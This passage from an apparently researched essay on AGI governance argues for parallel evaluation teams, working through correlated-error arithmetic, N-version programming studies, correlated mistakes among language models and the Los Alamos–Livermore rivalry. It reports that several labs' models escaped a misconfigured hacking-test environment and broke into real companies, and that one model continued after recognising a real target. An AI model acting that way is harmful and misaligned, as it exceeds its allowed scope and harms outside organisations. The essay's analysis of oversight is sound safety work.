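Physicists could also wait. A false discovery at 750 GeV would have been embarrassing and wasted a lot of theorists' time, but nobody had to act on the result in December 2015. An AGI project might have to decide within weeks whether to continue a training run, while expensive computers stood idle and its leaders worried about a country outside the treaty. It would need to decide beforehand what to do if the evidence remains at the equivalent of two or three standard deviations, as it may most of the time.

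### What a second team would cost

The cheapest arrangement is to have two teams evaluate the same model. This requires extra staff and some computing power for tests, but no second training run. It could catch mistakes in the testing itself, such as the faulty grader that made Claude look worse than it was in OpenAI's tests. But if both teams found a serious flaw, the project would have no other model for comparison and might not know what caused the flaw.

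Alternatively, the teams could start from the same partly trained model and finish training it in different ways. If only one of the finished models misbehaved, the later stage of training would be the most likely cause. A flaw in the shared starting model would probably show up in both teams' tests or in neither. To find out whether different data and methods would avoid such a flaw, the project would need two complete training runs, which would be much more expensive.

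Figures from Juijn and colleagues give a rough idea of what a computing campus for a second team would cost. In 2024, they estimated that a competitive European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on at most five campuses, and that 40,000 on one campus would be enough to train a model comparable with those the leading companies were then developing. The buildings and equipment for the whole laboratory would cost about €24.5 billion, so one such campus for a second team would have cost about €5 billion, before energy and staff. It would probably cost more today.

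Juijn and colleagues accept this kind of expense because they think that trying one approach after another would leave Europe too slow to catch up. A project with no close competitor would have less need to hurry. It could have a second team repeat important work on the same machines after the first team had finished. That would save money on hardware but delay every decision that depended on comparing the two teams' results.

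A well-funded project could also train several smaller models instead of one large one. If Intelsat for AGI could afford a training run ten times larger than would otherwise happen, the top of its range, it could instead pay for three runs, each still more than three times larger. An organisation whose main purpose is safety should find it easy to give up some capability so that it can compare models, but the choice would be much harder for one whose members had joined to stay ahead.

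Giving the second team a much smaller model would save more, but a model trained with a tenth of the computing might never show the behaviour the team was supposed to look for. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that people do not understand well how performance depends on the computing used in training.

### The pressure to merge

A second team looks most wasteful when the first appears to be succeeding, because the first team wants more computing power, the second has found nothing wrong, and governments want results. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule would allow the teams to merge at this point. That makes sense if the teams exist to search for a direction worth pursuing, since the project has found one. But if the second team exists to check the first, this is about the worst time to merge them, because the project is about to commit to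 one method and needs somebody who is not already persuaded by it.

Leaders could end the competition between teams without announcing a merger. Under Juijn and colleagues' plan, the people in charge of the laboratory also divide its computing power, so they could gradually cut a team's share until it could do little work, while keeping it on the organisation chart. They could also move its best researchers to the more successful team, or hold so many joint meetings that the two groups gradually came to think alike.

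CERN's management could not easily merge ATLAS and CMS, because they are separate machines and combining the collaborations would not turn them into one detector. Two AI teams are separated mostly by access permissions and a computing budget, both of which a director can change quickly. But the United States kept two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, for decades, so physical separation and a long-term political commitment can preserve duplication even in secret work.

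Petropoulos and colleagues offer a partial solution, although they designed it for a different problem. They would reserve at least 25% of their laboratory's spending on computing and staff for basic research, because they expect the money to drift towards quick, practical results otherwise. An AGI project could likewise reserve a share for its second team, and require that team's written verdict before training or deploying a more capable model. The reserve would have to cover the team's computing as well as its salaries, or the team might be unable to run its tests.

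Separate legal bodies with their own budgets and directors, like Bengio's laboratories, would be even harder to merge. They might also race one another, particularly if the project gave more computing to whichever produced the more capable model. The project could avoid some of this racing by rewarding teams for finding flaws in each other's work, and by guaranteeing their budgets for several years whether or not they found any.

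## How much a second team adds when teams share errors

Suppose a project asks two teams to look for the same flaw in a model, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both will miss the flaw one time in a hundred. But two teams in the same field have usually read the same papers, and they may run similar tests and have the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like. The second team is then more likely to miss a flaw that the first team missed.

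### The arithmetic of two teams

Call each team's probability of missing the flaw *p*, and the correlation between their misses *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the teams always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability of a joint miss if the teams are independent, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, each team's score has a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the probability of a joint miss minus p², and the correlation r is that covariance divided by the variance. The probability of a joint miss is therefore p² plus r times p(1 − p).

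With p = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation (r) | Both teams miss the flaw | Second team misses a flaw that the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second team reduces the share of flaws missed from 10% to 5.5%. A single team that missed only 5% would do slightly better, so the project might get more for its money by improving the first team's methods than by hiring a second team to repeat them.

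A project would have to estimate r for its own teams, which it could do by planting flaws in some models and counting how often both teams missed them. With 100 planted flaws, it should expect one joint miss if the teams were independent and about three if r were 0.2, a difference small enough that chance could easily explain it. It would need several hundred planted flaws to distinguish the two cases with reasonable confidence.

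Shared errors become harder to measure as the teams get better, because the errors both teams miss become too rare to count. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that at the very low failure rates such software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for it to be accepted without experimental evidence.

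### Why separate teams miss the same things

Much of the theory comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions together and uses the majority answer. The method works very well if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in the 1980s that even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others for everybody. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reviews this work and adds that programmers with similar training tend to misread ambiguous specifications in the same way.

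Suppose, for example, that nine in ten flaws are easy and a team misses each of them with a probability of 5%, while the rest are hard and a team misses each with a probability of 55%. Each team then misses 10% of flaws overall. But two teams both miss a flaw 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. More than nine in ten of those joint misses are hard flaws.

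In general, the probability of a joint miss is p² plus the variance in difficulty across cases. Variance cannot be negative, so teams that use the same approach can never do better on average than independent teams, and they do as well only if every case is equally hard. In the example, the correlation is 0.25.

Adding more teams of the same kind helps less and less. Five independent teams would all miss a flaw once in 100,000 times, but five teams that share errors, as in the example, would all miss one about once in 200. If the method that all the teams used could not detect 2% of flaws, the joint miss rate could never fall below 2%, however many teams the project hired.

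Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. The benefit of a second team then depends on whether the same cases are hard for both methods. Suppose one flaw in ten is hard for the first team and easy for the second, another is hard for the second and easy for the first, and the other eight are easy for both. With the same percentages as before, each team still misses 10% of flaws, but both miss the same flaw only 0.75% of the time. That is slightly lower than the 1% expected if their errors were independent, because the flaws that are hard for one team are easy for the other.

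The project therefore gains more from a second team whose blind spots differ than from one that is merely separate. It might even prefer a less accurate team with an unusual method. If the second team in the last example were one and a half times as likely to miss every kind of flaw, it would miss 15% of flaws overall. Both teams would still miss only about 1.1% of the same flaws, roughly a third as many as two better teams that shared a method.

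### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

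Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such tests would have been about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs shared errors much more than the average pair did. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those tests too. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The correlation between their failures was about 0.6, although their programmers studied on opposite sides of the country.

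Many of the shared faults were mistakes about geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes.

About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that ordinary testing removes the faults peculiar to one programmer and leaves those common to many. Something similar could happen in an AGI project if two teams compare results and fix whatever they disagree about. They would disagree less over time, but most of the remaining flaws would be ones neither team could see.

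Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They warned that their result might not apply to other problems, and the programs they tested were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and accepted 48 of the 69 programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the language did not remove this excess.

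Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 avoided the shared faults completely and never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, more than the average single program, so they usually got no benefit from having three members.

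The two studies reach different conclusions about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and thought that none of the common faults came from it. Both explanations are relevant to a single project, whose teams might all work from one official definition of a dangerous model. Any gap in that definition would affect every team, and even a perfect definition would not stop them from making the same mistakes in reasoning.

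### Language models that share mistakes

Human teams increasingly rely on AI to test AI. Claude served as auditor and scorer in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts. Two teams with separate staff could therefore make the same errors because their AI tools make them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

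Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Among the 71 models, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their remaining mistakes tended to be. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues (2025), also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, even rival companies will become less useful as checks on one another.

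The 60% is the share of joint errors in which both models gave the same wrong answer. It is not a value for r, which depends on how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two measures by counting how often both models give the same wrong answer among all cases where at least one is wrong. When a safety check has only two verdicts, safe or dangerous, two teams that both pass a dangerous model have necessarily made the same error.

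Polling many models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often overruled a correct minority.

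Confidence does not reliably expose a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to measure the overlap in errors well, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant.

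These are mostly tests of knowledge, which may not predict how well models judge safety. But Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers, which is closer to what an AI evaluator does. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong.

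A monopoly would probably make this harder to avoid. All the project's judges might descend from the same starting model, and no other developer could supply a judge of similar ability. The project could keep an older or differently trained family of models for testing, even if less capable, for the same reason it might keep a less accurate team with an unusual method.

### One contractor for four rivals

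Competing companies can also share a source of error directly. In 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a startup called Irregular to test their models' hacking skills. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular had accidentally left its test machines connected to the internet, and models from all four companies broke into real organisations.

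A Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside company's online service, Hamit (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. The same thing had happened in tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

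The press had treated these as separate escapes, although Irregular said that all four companies' incidents were part of one issue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Observers can therefore overcount evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety. Four companies losing control of four models would say a lot about the models, but one badly configured test environment says more about a supplier. (OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a separate case, in which the models broke out through an unknown vulnerability.)

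Four sets of safety staff missed the open connection for weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open until late July. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July of its role in the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to start searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found all three incidents by 24 July, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified the other companies in late July. A single project could copy this by requiring every team to search its records after an incident anywhere in the organisation, but the team with the first incident would have to report it.

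Although the companies shared a contractor, their models did not all behave alike once they were online. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a target was real, whereas Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. There are too few incidents to rank the models.

A project with parallel teams should therefore check what the teams have in common, including the starting model, the test environment, the automatic graders and any outside contractors. A single authority may do this better than a market, because it can order every team to list its suppliers, while rival companies may not know that they use the same one.

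### Who has to object

The project also needs a rule for combining the teams' verdicts. Suppose it has five teams, each passing 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly objecting to 5% of safe ones. The table compares three rules. The middle column uses the earlier example in which some flaws are hard for every team, and the other two assume independent errors.

| Rule for stopping a system | Passes a dangerous system, independent misses | Passes a dangerous system, shared hard cases | Stops a safe system |
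|---|---|---|---|
| Any one team objects | 0.001% | 0.5% | 23% |
| At least three teams object | 0.9% | 6% | 0.1% |
| All five teams object | 41% | 30% | less than 0.001% |

Giving every team a veto is by far the safest rule against missed dangers, but it also causes the most false alarms. If each of five teams wrongly flags 5% of safe systems, and does so independently, at least one team will block a safe system 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). That rate would be lower if the teams tended to raise false alarms about the same systems, and it would fall to 5% if they always did.

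Majority voting seems like a good compromise only if the teams are independent. When the same cases are hard for every team, a majority vote of five teams passes 6% of dangerous systems, not much better than the 10% that one team passes alone. The vote on Colombian law failed for a similar reason. A veto would let a correct minority prevail, but also a mistaken one.

Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous systems are. Suppose the project has to judge 1,000 systems, and one in ten is dangerous. Compared with a single team, five teams with a veto and shared hard cases would stop between nine and ten more dangerous systems and about 159 more safe ones, or roughly 17 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous system caught. A project that feared a catastrophe might accept this, but its member governments would probably complain.

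False alarms matter less if stopping causes little disruption. Knight and Leveson describe a signalling system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden in which two different programs did the same job, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. An AGI project could likewise treat an objection as a reason to pause until another team has examined the evidence, not to abandon the model for good.

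Each rival company decides for itself whether to release its system, and none can veto another's release, so the public is exposed as soon as one of them makes a mistake. If five independent companies each have a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A single project with internal checks no better than the average company's would have a 20% chance.

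This is one of the strongest arguments for a single project, but it assumes that each company's risk stays at 20%. Scrutiny by rivals could make each company more careful, while racing could make it less so. Rivalry would have to cut each company's risk to about 4.4% to bring the combined risk for all five down to 20%. Correlated errors would also bring the combined risk below 67%. If all five companies always failed together, it would be 20%, but any failure would then expose the public to five dangerous systems at once.

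The comparison also leaves out how much harm each release would do. If one company's system went wrong while four others stayed safe, those four might help to contain it, as Bengio hopes his network of laboratories would. If a single project's system went wrong, there might be no comparable system to help. A single project could therefore make a disaster less likely but more harmful if it happened.

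### When one success is enough

The same arithmetic favours using many teams when the project is searching for a method. The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel research in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). When nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, an organisation may save time and money by starting several and continuing with the best once it has learned more.

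That reasoning assumes that the organisation can recognise a success. Suppose ten programmes each try to find a safe way to build AGI, and on average one succeeds and nine produce methods with a hidden flaw. A team then checks all ten. Even if it never rejects a sound method and misses only 10% of the flawed ones, it will pass an average of 0.9 flawed methods for every sound one, so almost half of the methods it passes will be unsafe.

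A second, independent checking team would reduce the unsafe share of approved methods to about 8%. If the second team's misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first team's, the share would still be about 33%. Each additional approach a project tries is another chance for an unsafe method to pass the checks, so a wide search needs more independent checking than a narrow one. Spending the whole budget for parallel teams on the search would therefore be a mistake.

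Correlation also affects the search. If all ten programmes rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models learn, they may all fail. Nelson's argument and the case for a second team of checkers are both strongest when the approaches are really different.

### How extra checks can reduce care

So far, p has stayed the same when the project adds a team, but people may behave differently once they know somebody else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001 led to demands for more guards at American nuclear facilities. He argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

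Sagan gave three reasons, which carry over quite easily to an AGI project. An extra part can bring down the whole system, as when one of the new guards is working for the attackers. In a laboratory, each new team with access to the model weights gives a spy another opportunity. Guards may also do less because they assume the others will do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. Finally, an organisation that feels protected may overcompensate by taking bigger risks. Directors with two safety teams might let a model do things they would not have allowed with one.

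*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures that bring down the whole system. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guards, or real AI researchers, slacken in this way.

Knight and Leveson noted that some advocates of N-version programming thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would compensate. One suggestion was that mail-order software written by hobbyists might be good enough.

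Even a moderate loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second team. Suppose one careful team misses 10% of flaws. The project adds a second team, both relax, and each now misses 20%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both teams miss a flaw 12% of the time, so the project is less safe than it was with one team. At that correlation, the second team stops being useful once each team's miss rate rises above about 17%.

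The project could watch for a team doing less work by giving each team its own set of planted flaws and tracking the share each one misses. If it tracked only what the two teams caught together, one team could do less and less work for years without the project noticing, while the other caught the flaws it missed.

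## Two weapons laboratories under one government

Since 1952, the US government has had two laboratories that can each design the nuclear part of a warhead: Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. No American company may compete with them, so they are the longest test of rivalry inside a state monopoly. It is uncertain how many serious errors the second team caught.

### Why the government opened Livermore

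In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, much sooner than Western experts expected, according to an anniversary history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022). President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion to produce a far larger explosion. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop it, and with the Air Force's support he campaigned for a second laboratory.

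The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, resisted. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, names two leading opponents: the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and now chaired the AEC's advisory committee. In October 1951, the committee recommended testing a hydrogen device but still opposed further research on such weapons, according to *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), a blog post sympathetic to Livermore's founders.

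The opponents gave way partly because Ernest Lawrence, who ran a physics laboratory at Berkeley, had a cheap proposal. He was already building a particle accelerator on a disused naval air station at Livermore, and his young physicists had impressed the AEC by taking measurements at a nuclear test in 1951. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that a ready-made site and staff had helped change their minds. Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. At first, its main job was to help Los Alamos.

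*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (National Academies, 2015) says that a second laboratory also reduced the risk of groupthink and blind spots among weapons designers. But Hacker's history contains little evidence that Livermore's founders meant it to catch Los Alamos's mistakes. Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb sooner, and Lawrence wanted to expand his laboratory into weapons work.

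Livermore's first designs, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini Atoll in 1954, produced so much less energy than predicted that some observers called them "fizzles". The National Academies treat these failures as evidence that the new laboratory was taking a fresh approach. Hacker attributes them more to the inexperience of designers who were trying to rework ideas that Los Alamos had passed over.

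Livermore kept growing anyway. It soon had more than a thousand staff, and its budget doubled in a year to $14 million. By 1955 its designs had begun to succeed. A director who judged the second team by its early results might well have closed it in 1954.

### How the laboratories competed

During the Cold War, the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions, in which each laboratory proposed a warhead to meet the same requirements. In a full competition, the designers engineered their ideas, built a prototype and carried out a nuclear test. The competitions helped make hydrogen bombs small enough for submarine missiles and also improved safety, for example through explosives less likely to go off by accident.

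The government made sure the losing laboratory still had work, which a company that lost a contract could not count on. It usually gave the detailed work to the laboratory whose design had won, but occasionally gave it to the other one to even out their workloads.

While nuclear tests continued, the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now. Reviews were especially common after a failed test. In one famous case, Los Alamos caught the kind of error a second team exists to catch. Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and had already begun preliminary testing when Los Alamos showed that the idea would not work.

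The two teams were not completely separate. A third laboratory, Sandia, designed the non-nuclear parts of warheads. It opened a branch at Livermore in 1956 so that each weapons laboratory would have its own partner, but the National Academies note that both branches relied on the same groups in Albuquerque for components such as the radar. A mistake by one of those groups could have ended up in both teams' warheads.

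### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, Los Alamos detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. Its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Castle Bravo remains the largest American nuclear test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

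The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood the two forms of lithium in their fuel. They supposedly expected only lithium-6 to add much to the explosion, but lithium-7 can also produce tritium, a fusion fuel, when fast neutrons hit it.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject this explanation. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield. They then asked Livermore for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions. Few documents explain how scientists resolved the discrepancy at the time, so the real cause may never be known.

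Livermore probably could not have caught the mistake in 1954. It was only 18 months old, and neither laboratory could yet predict such explosions reliably. Los Alamos badly underestimated the power of one bomb, and within a few weeks Livermore badly overestimated the power of another in the same test series.

Whether a more experienced second laboratory would have caught the error depends on its cause. If the usual explanation were right, a second team that took its data from the same literature would have had the same gap. The first published measurements of the lithium-7 reaction appeared on the day of the test, and their figure for part of the process was about a seventh of the modern one. But by July, Los Alamos had reached a figure close to today's, mostly by analysing measurements that already existed. A team that had studied the reaction earlier might have found that figure before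 the test.

If the equations for materials were at fault, two teams using their own equations might have made quite different predictions. Nobody could have told from the disagreement which prediction was right, but it would have been a good reason to prepare for a larger explosion and clear a wider area.

The lithium-7 story is an error that two rival laboratories shared. It appears in internal Los Alamos documents and in a history of Livermore by Bruce Tarter, a former director there. Both laboratories had the skill to check it, but apparently neither published a correction until 70 years after the test. The new result is stronger because two sets of codes agree on it, although the codes may draw on some of the same measurements.

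### Checking warheads without exploding them

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,032 tests. Designers then had to judge ageing warheads from computer simulations, smaller experiments and old test results. The laboratories began to review each other's work more often and more formally, and they tried several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who did the checking | Who received the results |
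|---|---|---|
| Dual revalidation of the W76 warhead, 1996–97 | Two independent teams, one from each weapons laboratory and its Sandia partner, each assessed the whole weapon | Officials planning the warhead's refurbishment |
| Red teams, required by law since 2003 | Experts from all three laboratories challenged the design team's assumptions | The director of the laboratory responsible |
| Independent assessments, set up in 2008 | The other weapons laboratory assessed each warhead with its own models and codes | The director responsible, for use in an annual assessment letter |
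| Reliable Replacement Warhead study, 2000s | Each laboratory criticised the other's proposed design | A large meeting that included defence and nuclear officials |

The W76 exercise most closely resembled having two teams evaluate the same AI model in parallel. It was also the most cumbersome, and the laboratories replaced it with smaller reviews. Livermore was still managing the independent assessments for four types of weapon in 2020, according to the government's *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020).

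Some current and former laboratory directors told the National Academies that these assessments work because nobody wins or loses. The results go privately to the director who asked for them, and no funding depends on them. The replacement warhead study, which did have a winner and a loser, found real improvements to both designs. But having to criticise each other in front of their customers left both laboratories resentful and mistrustful of the government for years. Congress then cancelled the programme before either laboratory had built a prototype.

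Criticism is easier to accept when it is made privately, but it is also easier to ignore. A director told by a rival laboratory that a warhead has a problem could play the finding down, particularly if the problem would be expensive to fix. An AGI project could let teams answer technical criticism privately first, as the National Academies recommend for future design competitions, and then send the criticism and the answer to people outside the teams.

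### What the National Academies found

Congress ordered the 2015 study, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the laboratories, sponsored it. The committee's members held security clearances and met managers and staff at all three laboratories. They sent specific questions in advance but relied on each laboratory to choose the speakers and topics. The members also had connections with the laboratories, which gave them expertise but made them less independent.

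They judged that peer review was working well. Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of which involved only its own people. Los Alamos and Livermore used different codes and different equations for the behaviour of plutonium, so agreement between them was stronger evidence than getting the same result from running one simulation twice. When they disagreed, working out the reason sometimes improved both laboratories' models.

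However, the National Academies found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. They thought this was partly because the designers were good at their jobs, and partly because designers often find their own mistakes while preparing to face expert critics. These designers apparently took more care when they knew someone else was checking, not less as Sagan had worried, perhaps because they had to defend their work in person.

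The committee also looked for problems that reviews had missed and found no clear examples. This is weak evidence that reviewers missed nothing, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that both laboratories overlooked could stay in a warhead indefinitely, and the committee had no independent way to find it.

Outsiders made some of the best corrections, so two rival laboratories that share a profession may still need somebody from outside it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in part of a warhead's safety system that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories adopted.

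Sandia once had something like a second team. In the 1990s, its California and New Mexico sites checked each other's work, but Sandia later combined their work in one programme. The National Academies do not say when the mathematical error arose, so they give no grounds for blaming the merger. They advised Sandia to use more outside experts, because insiders can be too close to a system to notice subtle weaknesses.

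The committee also saw a risk that Los Alamos and Livermore would become too alike. Staff were moving between the two, and the government was encouraging them to share codes and methods. The committee recommended that both keep their own design teams and continue to use different approaches.

Finding a problem did not guarantee that anyone would fix it. The Air Force or Navy sometimes did not make the changes reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. Parallel teams in an AGI project would need somebody with the power to act on their findings, or to stop work until someone else did.

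The laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, and within a decade or so they would have no designers left with direct experience of nuclear testing. The committee proposed a new competition about every five years, in which the laboratories would build a prototype that would never enter service and test it without a nuclear explosion.

Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* pointed out that such exercises could still lead to new weapons, a concern the earlier replacement warhead study had also raised. Some design work has since resumed. By 2024, the government was studying options for a new warhead, the W93, according to NNSA (2024).

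### What made the rivalry real, and what it cost

Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals even though the University of California ran both for more than 50 years under contract to the same government agency. They had separate directors, budgets and sites, and Livermore developed its own technical culture because its job was to try different designs from Los Alamos.

Livermore also had supporters whom the AEC did not control. When Teller failed to persuade the AEC to create a second laboratory, he went to the Defense Department and to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. By late March 1952, he had so many allies that the AEC felt it had to agree. The second team in an AGI project would be similarly hard to close if some member governments had a stake in keeping it, even if the project's director wanted to close it.

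But a team with powerful friends can also lobby for things the world would be better off without. Markoff (2011), in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, reported on Sybil Francis's research into Livermore's history. As his title suggests, the competition that produced new designs also helped drive the arms race. A laboratory whose income depends on new weapons has a reason to argue that the country needs them. Two AI teams could similarly compete to persuade governments to pay for larger and more dangerous models.

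The rivalry also caused a lot of bad feeling. Washington Monthly describes Los Alamos scientists who thought Livermore was radical and potentially dangerous, while Livermore's scientists thought Los Alamos was stodgy. It reports that historians still think the rancour was worth it because it gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. This is doubtful for the first device, which Los Alamos tested in November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos, but Livermore's designers had little time to contribute.

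Nobody seems to have worked out the total cost of the duplication or compared it with the value of the errors caught. Preparing the reviews alone took a lot of staff time. The government accepted the expense partly because it wanted better weapons, and got checking as a by-product. An AGI project that wanted only the checking would have to justify the whole cost by the value of the checking.

### Where AI differs

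A nuclear test usually showed clearly, within a fraction of a second, whether a design worked. If a design produced a tenth of its predicted yield, its supporters could not explain the result away for long. An AGI project has no equivalent test for misalignment, so two teams could disagree about a model for years, or agree and both be wrong without finding out.

The period since 1992 is a better comparison, because the laboratories have had to vouch for weapons they cannot fully test. But they can still compare their simulations with the results of more than a thousand past explosions, and most of the warheads they judge use designs that had already been tested. A project building the first AGI would have no such record of past tests.

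A test can itself cause an accident, as Bravo did. The explosion proved the prediction wrong, but only after it had spread fallout over inhabited islands. If an AGI project could discover a certain flaw only by letting a model act freely in the world, it might find out too late for that to be useful.

America's nuclear monopoly also applied only within its borders. The Soviet threat gave Congress a reason to pay for two laboratories and to listen when one claimed the other was too slow, even though Soviet scientists did not review American designs. The National Academies list a strong sense of foreign threat among the key elements of weapons design during the years of testing. Intelsat for AGI might face similar pressure from a rival if China stayed outside it, but MAGIC would have no such rival if it worked as intended.

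After the Cold War, full design competitions stopped but mutual review increased, so review may depend less on having an enemy than competition does. But the United States still had nuclear-armed rivals, and it already had two large laboratories with 40 years of separate history. An AGI project with no outside rival would have to create that separation from scratch and persuade its members to keep paying for it when nothing seemed wrong.

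## Separating those who build models from those who test them

Los Alamos and Livermore checked each other's designs, but both laboratories existed to build bombs. An AGI project could assign the checking to people who do not build models and whose careers do not depend on the next model's success. The more detailed proposals include such evaluators but differ on how much power they should have. That power probably matters more than whether the evaluators work in a separate department.

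### What makes an evaluator independent

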